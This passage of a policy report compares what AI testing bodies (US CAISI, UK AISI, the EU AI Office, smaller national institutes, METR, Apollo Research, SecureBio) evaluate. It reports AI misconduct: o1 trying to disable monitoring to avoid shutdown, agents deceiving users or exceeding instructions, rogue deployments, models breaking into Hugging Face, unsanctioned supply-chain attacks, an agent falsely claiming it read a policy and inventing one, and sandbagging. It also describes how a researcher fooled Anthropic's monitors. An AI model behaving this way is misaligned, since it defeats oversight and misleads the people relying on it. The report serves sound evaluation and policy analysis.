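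Stanciuc reported that, according to a White House official, the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and talks on next steps were under way. The framework covers only cybersecurity. On September 10 CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it. In October the Federation noted that there was no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

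It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps the exact threshold too. The case for withholding the partner criteria is much weaker, because publishing them would reveal little about how to attack a computer network. Without them, a hospital or local utility that doesn't get early access to a model cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or was never considered.

The order deepens cyber coverage but adds no new domains. Developers and the UK institute already test models for hacking ability. The NSA's tests could be a valuable replication if they use different methods, but outsiders cannot check whether they do. The order creates no comparable process for biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control.

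### White House influence over CAISSI

CAISI's mandate leaves many choices to the centre's leaders, who have changed often. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

Meanwhile, White House officials were becoming involved in managing the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information in October. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre. The administration now planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the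 two men.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement of informal reporting in a November 8 story carried by ABC News. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change but differ on how formal it was. Both rely on unnamed officials, and the AP's sources had already left the government.

The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. The force's job is to implement an accord between the White House and six leading developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards under this plan. It remains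 unclear from these accounts who decides what CAISSI tests and publishes.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" can be read broadly or narrowly. A director could cite this year's rogue agents to justify testing for loss of control, or cite the three listed examples to justify leaving it out. White House officials could therefore greatly change what the institute tests without rewriting its mandate.

Closer White House management could also make the government's tests less independent of one another. The NSA director must consult Cairncross, among other officials, about covered frontier models. If Cairncross also helps to direct CAISSI, agreement between its open tests and the NSA's secret ones would be weaker evidence than agreement between two separately run groups. But shared management could stop CAISSI and the NSA from running the same test twice.

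### What "security" means at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute has a much broader mission than CAISI. It aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it studies risks to national security and public safety and ways to reduce them. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff.

The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025 and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, the director's account of the institute's work, describes the new remit as clearer and more focused. The change did exclude some subjects, but the institute kept a far wider range of work than "security" might suggest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, divides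 its testing into six areas:

- **Cyber:** whether models can find weaknesses in software and carry out attacks.
- **Chemistry and biology:** scientific knowledge, writing laboratory instructions, and helping people when experiments go wrong.
- **Autonomy:** simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers.
- **Loss of control:** abilities that could help a model escape human control.
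- **Safeguards:** how hard it is to get past a company's protections against misuse.
- **Societal impacts:** influence on people, and the use of AI in critical sectors.

The institute also works on alignment and on control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it had bad aims. Together, these research areas cover most of the subjects missing from CAISI's mandate.

The clearest example is the UK institute's 2025 study in *Science* of what makes AI persuasive, which had more than 76,000 participants. A government could call this security research, since a hostile state might use persuasive models to influence voters. But the study was not limited to such cases, and its findings also apply to ordinary chatbots.

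The institute's research on emotional reliance is harder to describe as "security" work. The institute found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and it uses randomised trials to measure emotional dependence. It has also studied how far people trust AI agents with high-stakes tasks, such as transferring assets.

In its work on loss of control, the institute tests both what models can do and what they do unprompted. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Some models could also sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test, when researchers told them to. The institute had found no evidence of models attempting to self-replicate or sandbag unprompted. These results cover models released up to October 2025, so newer models may perform differently.

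The evidence for some of this work is newer than for the rest. The institute tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for misaligned behaviour in autumn 2026, so its alignment research is still active. Its website still features the persuasion study beside a 2026 comparison of open-weight models' hacking abilities, so the institute still presents persuasion as part of its work, but this is little indication of how many people now work on it.

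### How well the mandates explain the published work

If mandates determined coverage, CAISI's publications would closely follow its list of tasks. The table matches those tasks to the publications NIST lists for the centre and to the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published with CAISI.

| Task in CAISSI's mandate | Published work that fits it |
|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Papers on the statistics of evaluation and on monitoring models after release; draft guide to measuring uplift; practices for handling incidents |
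| Agreements and unclassified evaluations | Research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined; chemistry benchmark with Scale AI |
| Assessing American and adversary systems, and finding weaknesses in adversaries' systems | Assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai |
| Coordination with other agencies | TRAINS; agreement to support evaluation when agencies buy AI |
| Representing the United States abroad | Practices agreed by the international network |

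Each task in the 2025 mandate has some matching published work, but this is weak evidence that the mandate caused that work. The taskforce's domains included cyber, biology and chemistry before the mandate existed, so Lutnick's list may have confirmed choices that the institute's staff and partner agencies had already made.

The work on Chinese models is better evidence, because it came after the mandate. The earlier entries on NIST's list include a joint test with the UK, misuse guidelines and work on AI agents, but no assessment of a Chinese model. After June 2025 the centre evaluated several DeepSeek models and, in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Chinese models were also becoming more capable, which would have given any evaluator a reason to test them. The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of the two 2026 models without a published instruction to examine adversaries'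 systems.

The mandate also covers American models, so it does less to explain why the centre has published so little about them. Access may be part of the reason. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, test it and publish the results, while an American developer shares an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement and could withdraw if it disliked the terms.

Political pressure is another possible reason. In August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News. The centre still publishes some material, and its list includes an entry on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out on August 14, and two guidance documents issued under the CAISSI name. The guidance explains how to test models but does not include CAISSI's own test results.

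CAISSI has also done some work close to the subjects its mandate omits. Its research blog has an article about cheating on AI agent evaluations, and one of the new guidance documents covers incidents during training and evaluation. Both are relevant to models that behave in unintended ways, and both fit under the general task of developing guidelines, but neither is a test of whether a particular model would escape human control.

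Backdoors are a clearer example of how a mandate can shape what an institute studies. CAISI must look for them in adversaries' systems, while the UK institute worked with Anthropic to study how small amounts of corrupted training data can plant a backdoor, which is a danger for any developer, as Beaumont describes. The British study is more useful than an examination of foreign models to a company that wants to know whether someone has tampered with its own.

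The UK institute's mission is too broad to explain why it chose persuasion or self-replication over other risks. Staff interests, access to models and money must account for much of that choice. CAISI has to spread its much smaller budget across six tasks. Even if its mandate included persuasion, it would need more money to study it or would have to move people from cyber and biology.

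## What the European Union and the other national institutes cover

The European Union tells developers which risks to assess, whereas the American and British governments tell their own institutes what to study. The EU also gives a regulator, the AI Office, the power to check developers' work. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, and enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

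The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", which are so capable that harm from them could spread across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The rules apply to models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The experts who led the drafting of the detailed rules in 2025 expected them to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and the three covered models they gave as examples were all American. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years.

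### The four risks that developers must assess

The Act defines systemic risk broadly, in terms such as harm to public health or fundamental rights. The specific domains come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most capable models, requires companies that sign it to assess four risks:

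- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** whether the model makes attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much worse.
- **Loss of control:** whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** whether the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

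Two of these, loss of control and manipulation of the public by domestic models, are not in CAISSI's mandate. The UK institute studies both by choice.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists many subjects to consider, including mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, animal welfare and the concentration of power. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A developer could decide that emotional dependence on chatbots fails the first condition, because weaker models cause it too. The Code therefore requires companies to consider these subjects but does not guarantee that anyone will test for them.

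For each of the four named risks, the developer divides capability into measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. It then tests the model's abilities and tendencies, and also its protections if the safety case depends on them. The developer may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

The developer sets the tiers itself. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office is enforcing the law using definitions it has little power over. Companies decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Anthropic's influence-campaign test, in which the company judged its own score, illustrates her concern. Under the Code, Anthropic would still make the first judgement about the risk, but it would have to justify its conclusion to the AI Office.

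Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model and its tests, but it has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names OpenAI as a signatory, so OpenAI should have assessed GPT-6.2 Astra for harmful manipulation, though there is no confirmed public record of such a test.

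### When the Code requires outside evaluators

The Code requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. There are two exceptions.

The first exemption covers a model that is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or that was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. This would often exempt a cheaper version of an existing model, but rarely a new flagship model. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model could need an outside cyber test but no outside biology test.

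The second exception applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can still release the model. This exception could matter most in domains with few specialists, where developers may follow the Code and document their search well but release models without outside testing.

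Evaluators must also get enough access, information and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. METR had ten for Mythos 5.1, which is not necessarily a breach, because the 20-day figure is an example and includes time to design and debug a test as well as run it.

"Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management. In July 2026 the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring independence to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The AI Office published its responses to the experts' concerns in October and said its views could still change.

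The Code also covers testing after release. Unless the first exception applies, developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the model's written reasoning is available, evaluators get that too. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, and they cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Outsiders who test public products under ordinary terms of service have often had no such protection.

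### What the AI Office can test itself

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the law when the company's documents are not enough to tell. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that the Commission appointed in June 2026. The office can appoint outside experts to carry out either type of evaluation.

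The European Commission can demand much deeper access than most evaluators get. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the systems that host it, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which helps keep test questions secret. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market.

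Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test advanced models but does not require it to test every one, or to test any before release. The law alone therefore does not show that any testing takes place. CAISI has no comparable powers and relies on developers' cooperation.

The Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents in the international network's third joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It has also hired outside help through a €9.08 million tender with six parts, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes. Five parts were for particular risks, of which four match the Code's named risks and one covers "sociotechnical" risks. The biological evaluations come from a group that includes SecureBio (2026), which has also won a contract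 from the American centre and tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI. If the Commission wanted to appoint SecureBio to evaluate a model, it would have to consider any contracts SecureBio had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

Another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, was already testing the American models Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra for hacking ability in September 2026, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It got access to Mythos 5 after five months of negotiations. Those talks began before the AI Office's powers took effect in August, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a company would respond to a formal demand.

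The AI Office may also want evaluators inside companies for longer periods. It plans a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders get employee-like access to internal models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) leaves open what evaluators could publish, what the company could redact and who would settle disputes about scope. These questions were also important in METR's eleven-week project at Anthropic.

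### Which duties are enforceable in December 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The table shows what the AI Office and other authorities can now enforce.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
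|---|---|
| Document general-purpose models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise training data | Enforceable since August 2 |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models | Enforceable since August 2 |
| The same duties for models on the market before August 2, 2025 | Developers have until August 2, 2027 |
| Tell users they are dealing with a chatbot, and label deepfakes | Enforceable since August 2 |
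| Avoid banned practices, such as harmful manipulation of users | Enforceable since August 2, with a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content added on December 2 |
| Follow the rules for "high-risk" AI systems | Postponed to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products |

The first, second, fourth and fifth rows draw on the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The December ban and the postponed dates come from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and the 2027 deadline for older models comes from the encyclopedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*.

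The Code does not appear in the table because it is not law. A company that doesn't sign it must still assess systemic risks, but can try to show in another way that it does so adequately. The Code's duty to use outside evaluators therefore applies only to companies that sign it.

The AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Under Article 92, such requests come before any compliance test.

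### The smaller national institutes

The other institutes lack the AI Office's power over American developers. Most are small units inside a ministry, a university or an existing public agency. The table includes India because it has announced a safety institute, although it was not a founding member of the international network.

| Country | Body and host | Started | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
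| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre | 2024 | Test of data leaks by AI agents |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, at ETRI, a state research institute under the science ministry | November 2024 | The same test, run on its own systems |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | Guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming |
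| Canada | AI Safety Institute, in the innovation ministry | November 2024 | Advice on what evaluators should publish |
| France | INESIA, which links existing agencies under the national security secretariat and the economy ministry | January 2025 | Advice on choosing which tests to run |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Announced November 2025 | Joint tests with the network |
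| Kenya | Represented by its government, without a separate institute, when the network began | – | Joint tests with the network |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a group of research institutions under the IT ministry | Announced January 2025 | Research on bias and deepfakes |

Few of these bodies began with a law that specified what they should test. South Korea is a partial exception, because its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute. Elsewhere, governments mostly created the institutes by announcement or by giving an existing organisation a new role.

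Most of their testing record comes from joint exercises. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* lists one report on testing models in different languages and another on testing agents. The agent exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. These are the domains in which Australia, Canada, France, Japan and Kenya have most clearly published tests. But a country named on a joint report may not have run every test in it. Only three members ran the cybersecurity tests on agents, for example, so taking part in the exercise doesn't show that a country tested agents for hacking.

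Japan's guide to safety evaluation shows one institute's own priorities more clearly. It covers fairness, misinformation and privacy as well as security, which are concerns for any business that offers customers a chatbot. It is guidance for companies on what to check rather than a test of any model. Canada's and France's advice is also about method, so it would help an evaluator in any domain but adds no coverage by itself.

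### South Korea and Singapore's test of data leaks

In January 2026 the Korean and Singaporean institutes published a test of whether AI agents can do routine office work without leaking sensitive data. Neither CAISI's mandate nor the UK institute's list of testing areas mentions this risk. The test involved no attacker, unlike most research on leaks, which studies attacks such as prompt injection. An agent could fail by emailing internal notes to a customer, for example.

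The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes 11 scenarios in which agents handled customer refunds, set up accounts and meetings for new employees, analysed sales data, or made bookings and payments for a user. The agents used simulated versions of common tools such as email, calendars and databases.

The institutes tested whether an agent would fail to recognise that information such as a password is sensitive, send information to the wrong audience, or break the organisation's rules on sharing data. For each task, researchers wrote 5 to 15 conditions that the agent had to meet, some about doing the job correctly and others about handling data safely. A separate AI model judged whether the agent met them, and people checked 10% of the runs.

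They tested three anonymous models. Model A was large and closed, Model B was large with open weights, and Model C was smaller with open weights. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with each model, for a total of 660 runs.

| Result | Institute | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that met every safety condition | Singapore | 57% | 36% | 14% |
| | South Korea | 35% | 14% | 3% |
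| Runs that met every safety and correctness condition | Singapore | 39% | 14% | 2% |
| | South Korea | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Share of applicable safety conditions met | Singapore | 84% | 70% | 64% |
| | South Korea | 79% | 60% | 60% |
| Safety conditions that did not apply | Singapore | 4.5% | 12% | 26% |
| | South Korea | 16% | 18% | 82% |

Even the best model often failed. One agent could not open the file containing the data-sharing policy. It reported that it had read the file, then made up a policy and followed it.

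The last two rows need to be read together. In South Korea's runs, Models B and C both met 60% of the applicable safety conditions, but this doesn't show that they are equally safe. Model C's score rests on only 47 conditions, against 365 for Model B. For Model C, 82% of the conditions never applied, usually because it had failed an earlier step. For example, an agent that fails to send an email can't leak anything in it.

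The two institutes ranked the models in the same order on fully safe runs, which makes the ranking more credible. The numbers are much less reliable. Model A completed 39% of runs both correctly and safely in Singapore but only 8% in South Korea. The institutes attribute such gaps to differences in their setups and in the software around the models. If only one institute had run the test, readers could easily have assumed its figure reflected the model alone.

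The AI judge was another source of error. Human reviewers disagreed with it on safety 18% of the time in both countries. It sometimes counted an agent as unsafe for looking at sensitive data, even when the agent disclosed nothing, so the results may overstate some leaks.

### Specialisation or local needs

The smaller institutes work on different risks from CAISI and the UK institute, possibly because they have chosen to cover what the larger institutes leave out. Or they may be responding to conditions at home, such as the languages people speak, the products people use and the lack of a leading AI developer whose unreleased models the institutes could test.

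The Korean and Singaporean account partly supports both explanations. The institutes note that leaks during ordinary work have been studied less than attacks, and that agents struggled with leaks in an earlier joint exercise, which gave them a reason to fill the gap. But they don't describe any agreement to cover data leaks while other institutes covered weapons or hacking. They also stress that leaks are a key risk for organisations that use agents, and they chose their scenarios from common uses. This fits the second explanation better, although refunds and staff onboarding are not unique to South Korea or Singapore.

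Language is a stronger example of local need, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. A country has an obvious reason to test models in the languages its people use. The network's report on testing across languages shows that its members take the problem seriously. A large English-speaking institute would also find this testing hard to do alone.

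The lack of a domestic developer explains less. It probably limits early access, and an institute without early access can more easily study how released products behave in ordinary use. But the institutes do not give this as a reason in their account of the data-leak test. France has a developer, Mistral AI, which has signed the EU's Code. The EU depends heavily on American models, yet its four named risks are close to the ones that American developers and the UK institute already test. The EU can require companies to assess those risks as a condition of selling in its market, while Singapore's institute has to find models it can access and questions it has the resources to answer.

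## What each third-party evaluator specialises in

No law or ministry requires third-party evaluators to test for particular risks. The best-known ones began by focusing on a single danger, built tests for it and still work mostly on it. Whether any outsider tests for a risk can therefore depend on what worried a few founders and donors several years ago.

### METR: autonomous work and AI research

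METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. For most of its history it measured what agents can do, from small code edits to AI research without human help. More recently it has also studied whether agents take actions that nobody intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions.

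METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. Because the scale is human working time, it can be used to compare models from different companies and years.

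Newer models have made this kind of testing much harder. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but did not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but had to base this judgment partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

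METR now also assesses whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved the non-public details that METR could disclose.

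METR's main conclusion, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work, or to appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

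One part of the project shows how much METR's access mattered. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Models at the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and a monitor could read that reasoning, so METR judged that the models would find the monitors very hard to beat.

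METR's central estimate in autumn was that AI had sped up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, but the factor could be as high as 3, Mowshowitz reports. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure.

Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED, and its other supporters include foundations, individuals and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss of control. METR has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, AI companies give it large amounts of free model use, which it would otherwise have to pay for.

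### Apollo Research: scheming and deception

Apollo Research (2024) started in May 2023 to study "deceptively aligned" models, which appear to share their developer's aims while pursuing others. For the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, it demonstrated that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive the people it was working for.

Apollo specialises in building scenarios that give a model a reason to scheme. In a well-known 2024 case, OpenAI's o1 was led to believe that its actions were monitored and that it would be shut down if it pursued its goal. It tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time, according to OpenAI's system card, which built on Apollo's research and is quoted by Bommasani and colleagues. Because the scenario was designed to tempt the model, the figure is weak evidence of how often o1 would do this in ordinary use.

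Apollo Research has since lost confidence in the usual form of outside testing, in which evaluators get the final version of a model shortly before release. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo points out that this behaviour arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually get access to a model. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company developing it, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Much of the risk depends on the monitoring and procedures around the model.

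Apollo proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees, and says it has taken steps towards becoming such an evaluator. It would gain work if companies agreed, so it isn't a neutral judge of the idea. But METR had also argued against relying on final tests, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess companies periodically instead of one model at a time. Apollo also offers a software product called Watcher, which could give it a source of income besides evaluations.

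### SecureBio: biology

SecureBio builds tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology and whether it refuses to. Its work on GPT-6.2 Astra is best known for finding missing refusals, which OpenAI then restored. SecureBio also measured the model's knowledge and found mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump in biological ability.

SecureBio could tell that the missing refusals were a change because it had run the same test on earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, in a similar configuration. An evaluator running the test for the first time would have seen a very low refusal rate without knowing that something had gone wrong since the last model.

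Governments provide part of SecureBio's funding through European and American contracts. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone get past DNA screening. Sequitur Research, another outside specialist in biology, tested the model on laboratory automation. That is a different part of the risk, so Sequitur's work could not have replaced SecureBio's.

### Hacking and safeguards

Businesses do more of the testing in cybersecurity, where an industry of paid testers existed long before language models. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, builds simulated networks and hacking challenges and measures how far models get in them. Another company, EquiStamp, builds and runs evaluations for clients. Investors and customers pay for this work, and the customers can include the developers whose models the companies test.

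Gray Swan and FAR.AI specialise in testing safeguards, which requires skill at getting around rules. Gray Swan, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, runs public contests with prizes for breaking models' protections. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, looks for ways through the layers of filters that developers put around their models. Both organisations can apply their tests in several risk domains, whereas SecureBio combines safeguard tests with expertise in one domain.

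### Why evaluators specialise

Evaluators start in fields that interest their founders. Apollo was working on deception before any company asked it to test a model for that, and it hired people and developed methods for this work. But an evaluator can change direction, as METR did when it moved from measuring models' abilities to assessing companies. The cost of test materials does more than founders' interests to keep evaluators in their fields.

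A good test of long tasks needs human baselines, which are records of how skilled people do on the same tasks. According to the essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, getting two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million, not including task design. Many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000.

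Once an evaluator has paid for the baselines, testing another model is comparatively cheap. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR ran 14 models on one updated set of tasks. A new organisation that wanted to make the same comparison would have to build its own tasks, which is expensive, or borrow METR's, along with any mistakes in them. It is easier to leave the subject to METR and work on something else.

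The advantage doesn't last, because the tests become too easy as models improve. METR's 38 hardest tasks could no longer set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 can do, so METR needs to keep paying for harder ones. Some cyber tests become too easy even faster. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) describes a request to EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit zero-days, serious software flaws that nobody had published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would need to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

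At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. If a software company fixed one, EquiStamp would have to replace it to keep the test up to date. One AI developer told Canal not to worry because its model could find new flaws on the open internet by itself. That would avoid the cost, but it would also let a model practise hacking on real systems, which seems reckless so soon after a safety test led to the Hugging Face breach.

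Reputation also keeps evaluators in their fields. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a sixth company could see that it handles secrets responsibly. A developer that trusts SecureBio with an unprotected model has little reason to try an unknown biology group. This is sensible for each company, but makes it hard for a second evaluator to get the experience it needs to compete.

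Staff are scarce too. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they trained their models. METR therefore has to compete with those companies on pay for the researchers it needs. Its website names 25 technical staff apart from its leadership, while UK AISI has more than 100. At that size, METR can't easily add a biology department. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund regular measurements of auditing capacity and its growth rate, which would show where the shortages are.

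Funders can influence what evaluators work on by attaching a purpose to their money. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds capability benchmarks, including one with METR in which models recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Epoch's *Support us* lists several grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million for general support, which Epoch can direct as it likes. An earlier grant of $2.74 million was for tracking data centres. The European AI Office's contract with METR is also for a specific purpose, help with loss of control.

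### Domains with one specialist

The table shows which third parties specialise in each domain and which government institutes could partly replace them. It leaves out the developers' own tests.

| Domain | Third-party specialists | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | METR | UK AISI, using simplified research tasks |
| Scheming and deception | Apollo Research, with some overlap from METR | UK AISI |
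| Biological misuse | SecureBio, Sequitur Research | UK AISI, the US centre at NIST |
| Cyberattack | Irregular, EquiStamp | UK AISI, the US centre at NIST |
| Safeguards | Gray Swan, FAR.AI, and SecureBio for biology | UK AISI |

Automated AI research has the least coverage, and METR is the only third party listed for it. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June 2026, but there is no confirmed outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to do AI research, although OpenAI put that model in its "High" tier for self-improvement. METR may have lacked the staff, since it was carrying out several assessments of Anthropic that autumn, or OpenAI may not have asked. No other third party was ready to run comparable tests.

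Testing for deception has a stronger backup. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would attack systems outside the limits of a cyber exercise. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software or services the target depends on. The institute simulated the whole exercise with other AI models, so no real system was at risk, and turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Without Apollo, OpenAI would still have had some outside evidence of misaligned behaviour, though from a narrower set of situations.

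METR and UK AISI are less separate than they appear in the table. UK AISI is one of METR's funders and partners, and METR now runs its tests on Inspect, evaluation software that UK AISI developed. These ties don't make METR's results unreliable, but a fault in Inspect could affect both organisations.

### Too little time, money and access

Even a specialist may not be able to test a model thoroughly. Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to a model with other testers. The developer capped their use of it, so they reached the limit before they could run large or thorough tests.

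Axios relied on a few people who work in evaluation and would benefit from better terms. Conditions seem to vary, judging by the autumn's tests. METR had two working weeks with some Anthropic models, and SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after first getting GPT-6.2 Astra. Those periods are longer than the worst cases Axios describes, but still short for designing a new test after seeing the first results.

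An evaluator that runs short of time usually does less testing and relies more on other evidence. METR's check of Mythos 5 used a deliberately minimal set of tasks. When those proved too easy, METR relied instead on trends and on information from Anthropic, which an outside evaluator is partly there to check.

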